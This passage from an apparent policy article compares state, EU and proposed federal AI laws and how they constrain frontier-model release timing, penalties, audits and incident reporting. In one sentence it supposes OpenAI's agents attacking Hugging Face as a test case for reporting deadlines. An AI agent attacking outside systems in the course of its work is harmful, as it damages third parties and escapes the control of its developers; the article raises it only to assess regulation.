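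The three state laws are firmer, but they also let companies set their own timetables. They can slow a launch if it would break a promise the company has published, such as a minimum testing time. They constrain a company less if it promises little, and the frameworks have been growing more flexible. The penalties are also small. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. That maximum equals about 18 hours of revenue for a company at the threshold.

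Incident reports might do more. If OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face while New York's law was in force, OpenAI would have had three days to report it, though the deadline starts when the developer learns of an incident, so it is little help if the victim notices first. Illinois goes further than the other states by requiring yearly audits. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes them as the first that any state has required. But a firm that releases a model every six weeks will release eight or nine between audits.

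The EU comes closest to regulating the days before a launch, through the safety reports and the 20-business-day testing benchmark in its Code of Practice. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. But in 2026 EU legislators also agreed to postpone the requirements for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI inside products that other safety laws already cover, they postponed the requirements to August 2028.

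Three proposals in the US Congress would directly affect how fast firms can release AI models. Transformer, a news site about AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* in December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, so launch dates would depend partly on how quickly the regulator acted. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

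Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside the companies, who could see whether a firm was using a new model for research during a waiting period. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which improves the chances of a strong law, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in about July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for having an automated AI researcher.
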